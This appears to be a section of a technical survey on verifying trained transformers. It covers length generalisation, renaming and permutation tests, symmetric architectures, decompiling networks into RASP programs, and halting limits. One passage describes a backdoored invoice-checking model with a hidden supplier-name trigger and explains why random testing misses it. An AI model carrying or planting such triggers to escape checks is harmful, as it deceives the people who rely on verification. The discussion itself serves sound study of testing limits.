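Most language models add a positional encoding, which gives the network information about each token's position. Both the fixed-precision bound C and the theorem on C-RASP apply to networks without one. These networks can still detect the order of tokens because each position receives information only from earlier ones.

Without some restriction on the positional encoding, no length bound is possible. If the encoding can change arbitrarily at position 1,000,000, a network can behave differently from there on, and tests on shorter inputs will not reveal it. Encodings learned separately for each position have this problem in practice, because training never sets the encodings for positions beyond the training length.

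The one-layer theorem of Izzo and colleagues allows a positional encoding that repeats every Δ positions and a score adjustment that depends only on the distance between tokens and is 0 beyond a distance of τ. Henry and colleagues instead allow some heads to see only the last W tokens. C₀ then grows by a factor of W · L + 1, and the proof for C₁ no longer works. With L = 12 layers and a window of W = 128 tokens, the factor is 1,537. They describe rotary encodings, which many current models use, as harder to treat. They also leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step in most transformers, because it would require further conditions on the arithmetic.

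None of these theorems shows that gradient training produces a network that agrees with the reference on short inputs. Yang and colleagues assume a learner that receives every input up to the bound and searches through all programs of a given size. Guess & Check is closer to practice because it favours functions that many parameter settings compute, as gradient training seems to do. But Henry and colleagues call Guess & Check an imperfect substitute and cite a case outside transformers in which gradient descent generalises better. The theorems about training graph neural networks have the same gap.

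Trained transformers usually work on inputs only somewhat longer than those they were trained on. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which networks generalised from 50 tokens to 150, or from 40 to 500, but became less accurate on long enough inputs. These networks were large enough to represent the correct solution, so the failures came from training. They suggest one possible reason is that the training data would have had to include impractically long inputs.

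## Testing whether a trained language model meets the conditions

A language model's weights correspond to a process template. A cutoff theorem would also need a formally stated property and a condition that limits what the model does with its input. One candidate condition is data independence (the program only stores, copies and compares values), which a compiler can check from the program's code. A network's weights don't list its operations like code does, so researchers rename values in the input and check whether the answer changes to match.

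### Renaming people and variables

A word problem about Anna's apples has the same answer if the apples belong to Omar. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) tested then-current models on school math problems with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell by up to 15%, and by up to 65% when the problems also contained irrelevant statements, according to Kutakh's summary in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026). *MathRobust-LV* (2025) argues that the benchmark changed several things at once, which makes it hard to tell what caused a drop. Only the name changes test data independence, because a new number usually changes the answer.

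Kutakh repeated the test with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by Anthropic, on 1,000 pairs of original and modified problems. Accuracy fell from 97.9% on the originals to 96.6% on the modified versions. The model solved only the original in 18 pairs and only the modified version in 5. Some originals occur in many pairs (one in 11 pairs), so a few problems could account for much of the difference.

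Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, test renaming separately from other changes. They renamed the variables in 1,051 problems from the Putnam competition for university students, using four kinds of names. In a problem about cones, for example, one version called the radius and height "monument" and "daybreak", and another gave the volume the misleading name "surfacearea". Across 18 models, renaming lowered accuracy only slightly. Accuracy fell much further when the researchers changed the problem itself but kept the plan of the proof.

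Renaming can appear to matter more in code. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked 14 models to predict what short Python functions return. They then replaced the variable names with common names from unrelated projects, which doesn't change what the functions return. The table gives the accuracy of the three commercial models, including under three other changes.

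| Model | Original | New variable names | Code rearranged | New inputs | Longer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% | 87.9% | 96.6% | 97.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% | 76.4% | 79.6% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 99.4% | 99.4% |

(The last two columns cover 684 of the functions, on which the original accuracies were almost the same.)

GPT-5.2 seems to lose almost a quarter of its accuracy when the names are changed. But it loses just as much when the code and its inputs stay the same and only the instructions get longer. It may therefore do unusually well on the original benchmark, perhaps because it saw the questions in training, rather than being especially sensitive to names. A renaming test therefore needs a control that changes something other than the names. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

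Misleading names can bias a model's answer in a particular direction. In *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) gave functions the variable names of unrelated functions. The models' outputs often followed the meaning of the new names instead of the code. The larger models tested, such as GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are old, but the cause the paper suggests is general. Names in real code usually do reveal what a function does, so training rewards a model for using them, which makes data independence less likely.

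### Correct answers and consistent answers

A model can answer correctly under every renaming and still not treat names alike. Suppose it must find truth values that satisfy "a or b", and it always makes only the alphabetically first variable true. If we swap the names, the formula becomes "b or a", and the model still makes a true. Both answers are correct, but renaming the first answer would make b true instead.

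Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, measured both things for GPT-5.2. It gave correct truth values for 99.73% of the formulas. To measure consistency, they renamed the variables of each formula in every possible way, reversed the renaming in the answers, and counted how many different answers remained. The score is

1 − (different answers − 1) / (renamings − 1)

The score is 1 if all the answers agree and 0 if no two do. A formula with five variables has 120 renamings, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.0103 on such formulas, which means it gave about 119 different answers on average. This inconsistency doesn't matter if the property is only that the answer is correct. But a cutoff proof that renames whole runs, like those for data-independent programs, would need the answers to match.

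Reordering the options in a multiple-choice test shouldn't change a model's answers, but it can do so without changing the model's accuracy. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) rotates the options of each question and defines the flip rate as the share of questions on which the chosen option changes. The accuracies under any two rotations can differ by at most this rate. A model that always picks the first of four options has a flip rate of 100%, but if the correct options are spread evenly across the four positions, its accuracy is 25% under every rotation.

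In *Consider, Then Choose* (2026), shuffling 20 options changed 17.8% of Qwen3-8B's answers and 11.0% of Gemma 4 12B's, both fairly small models. Moving only the implausible options still changed 15.3% and 6.0% of their answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites a study of four commercial models in which Tamba could detect a preference for certain positions only where accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. A model that gets nearly everything right may have the same preference, but it makes few errors in which the preference could show.

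### Why a passed renaming test is not a proof

Suppose somebody has trained a model to check invoices correctly, except that it approves every invoice from a supplier called Norvane. This hidden exception is called a backdoor, and the name is its trigger. If there are 50,000 possible supplier names, replacing the supplier's name at random 1,000 times has a 98% chance of missing the trigger. If the trigger is instead a sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 1.25 × 10¹⁴ possible sequences, and even a billion random tests would have less than a 0.001% chance of finding it.

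If 1,000 random renamings all pass, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all renamings would fail. But this bound applies only to names drawn at random, and someone who planted a trigger in the model can deliberately use the name that sets it off.

In a program, a name like Norvane would be a special constant, which the user could find in the code and account for when setting the threshold. In a trained network, the user doesn't know which names are special or how many there are. Even with a guarantee that at most one name is special, the user would have to check all 50,000 names. Training may also create exceptions that nobody intended, such as one for a company that the training data often mentions.

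### Building the symmetry into the network

An ordinary transformer learns a separate list of numbers for each token, so it need not treat two names alike. *Lexinvariant Language Models* (Qian Huang, 2023) replaces these lists with random ones that change from text to text, so the model can recognise a token only by where it occurs in the text.

*Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence* (Işık, Cinbis and Aydin Gol, 2024) did this only for tokens that should be interchangeable, such as the variables in a formula. Part of each variable's list of numbers is the same for all variables, and the rest is random. The symmetry is only approximate because different random numbers can still lead to different answers.

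Işık and Li made it exact. Their network processes one copy of the input for each variable. In that variable's copy, one fixed symbol stands for the variable itself and another for all the others. For the formula "a and not b", the copies are:

- for a: THIS and not OTHER
- for b: OTHER and not THIS

If we rename a to c and b to d, the network receives the same two copies. It processes both with the same weights and exchanges information between them through averages, which don't depend on the order of the copies. Each variable's score for being chosen in the answer comes from its own copy. Işık and Li prove that renaming the variables in the input therefore renames them in the output and changes nothing else. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, but in their tests consistency was always 100% despite rounding.

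The table compares these designs on two tasks, finding truth values for a formula and finding a run that satisfies a temporal-logic formula. Consistency is the score defined above, for formulas with five variables.

| Network | Truth values: correct | Truth values: consistency | Temporal logic: correct | Temporal logic: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary transformer | 95.6% | 76.0% | 98.2% | 91.8% |
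| partly random lists | 93.3% | 93.0% | 95.9% | 98.3% |
| one copy per variable | 98.0% | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |

The last two networks had harder training data, in which the variables always first appeared in the answers in the same order. An ordinary transformer trained on these data learned to rely on that order and got only 41.6% and 34.1% of the answers right.

Exact symmetry did not reduce accuracy when Işık and Li trained the network from scratch. When they converted an existing transformer and trained it further, accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.6% on truth values and from 98.0% to 95.1% on temporal logic. The converted network was a simpler version without the averages. That version was about as accurate when trained from scratch as when converted, so the loss seems to come from the simpler design.

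Computation grows with the number of variables. Işık and Li tested up to ten, while a real program can have hundreds. Their network also can't introduce a variable that isn't in the input, which a model that writes code often has to do.

No backdoor in such a network can depend on a variable's name. A trigger could still be a pattern, such as a variable that occurs exactly seven times, or a word outside the interchangeable set. Somebody has to define that set. Işık and colleagues say their method does not apply directly to natural language, where most words carry meaning. Even in code, a reader learns different things from the names "electricity bill" and "water bill".

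Renaming symmetry also doesn't limit how many different variables one has to check. The program described earlier that reports an error after marking a hundred different messages treats all messages alike, but a check with 99 messages misses the error. Işık and Li trained their network on formulas with up to five variables and tested it on longer formulas with up to ten. It solved 95% of the truth-value problems and 90% of the temporal ones. A theorem extending such results to any number of variables would need a further condition on how the network combines information about the variables.

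### Extracting a program from the weights

If we can translate a network into a short program, we can check the conditions by reading the program. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small transformers into such programs in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*. RASP is a family of programming languages whose operations resemble attention, and it includes C-RASP from the last section.

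Their method first turns the network into a program. They prove that the two compute the same function, provided that fixed linear steps can replace the network's normalization steps. The program can be very long, with 16,201,616 lines for a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a word.

The second step deletes lines and replaces learned tables of numbers with simple operations. It accepts a shorter program if the program's predictions match the network's throughout at least 90% of the sampled inputs. In the example, the three remaining lines count the letters and choose the most common one.

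Huang and colleagues trained the networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150.

| Tasks | Number of tasks | Network works on longer inputs | Short program found |
|---|---|---|---|
| algorithms, such as copying and sorting | 11 | 8 | 8 |
| formal languages, such as matching parentheses | 17 | 14 | 9 |

The method found no short program for the six networks that failed on longer inputs. For each task, the researchers kept the network that did best on long inputs, so these success rates don't apply to every training run.

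A short program can be easy to verify. One extracted program generates parentheses nested at most four deep. It allows an opening parenthesis if fewer than four are open, a closing one if at least one is open, and the end of the text if none are. The number of open parentheses therefore stays between 0 and 4. This inductive invariant proves the program correct for text of every length.

The proof about the program doesn't carry over to the network, because Huang and colleagues only tested that the two agree. The program and the network may disagree on up to one sampled input in ten, and no sampled input is longer than 150 tokens. Rounding also becomes a problem on longer inputs. The program compares the shares of opening and closing parentheses in the text so far, and in a text of n tokens, one parenthesis changes a share by only about 1/n. The exact translation from the first step avoids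 the mismatch between program and network, but it is no easier to verify than the network.

These networks have at most four layers, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to correspond to a simple program, though parts of one might. Other researchers have found attention heads in real language models that copy text the way one of the extracted programs does.

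### Does a finite context window settle the question?

Every deployed language model has a context window, the largest number of tokens it can read at once. This limits the length of the inputs that need checking, but the limit is too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁴⁶⁹, inputs of 100 tokens. A computer that checked a trillion of them per second would need more than 10⁴⁵⁰ years, and many context windows are far longer than 100 tokens.

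A practical theorem for language models would have to limit both the length of the inputs and the number of different tokens, under conditions that the trained model meets. Even if a theorem limited the check to inputs of ten tokens, there would be about 10⁴⁷ of them. If renaming symmetry also reduced the vocabulary to five representative tokens, fewer than ten million inputs would remain, which a computer could check.

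### Models that write down intermediate steps

Many language models write intermediate steps before they answer, or store notes in files and read them later. If this memory has no limit, the halting problem applies again.

Suppose a network has to simulate a Turing machine with five states and two tape symbols. At each step, it reads the current state and one symbol, then outputs the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. An ordinary program stores the tape and calls the network in a loop. The network has only ten possible inputs, so a user can quickly check them all. But this check doesn't show whether the loop ends, because that depends on whether the machine halts.

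The halting obstacle therefore applies to such systems even though each call has a short input and the network passes a complete check. A model that rereads its own text can use that text as its tape in the same way.

A real computer has limited memory, which bounds the number of steps, but this bound is too large to be useful, like the one set by the context window. One gigabyte of memory has about 2 to the power of eight billion possible contents. A designer can instead stop the system after, say, a thousand steps. This removes the halting problem but still leaves far too many inputs to try one by one.

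### Stating the property

A theorem also needs a property that a formula can express, such as "the output never contains this password" or "the agent never deletes a file without an earlier confirmation". "The model is harmless" is not such a property, because whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do with it. One could train a second network to recognise harmful answers and require that it never flags the model's output. This property is formal, but a proof of it would cover only what the second network recognises.

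Some formal properties don't depend on the language model. Suppose any number of agents edit a shared file, and a lock service lets an agent write only while no other agent holds the lock. To prove that two agents never write at once, the user can describe each agent as a process that may request or release the lock at any time. This covers everything the model could do, so the user doesn't need to examine its weights. As with the lock in the section on guards, checking three agents is enough for any number, provided that the service checks and grants the lock in a single step and the agents have no other way to write to the file.
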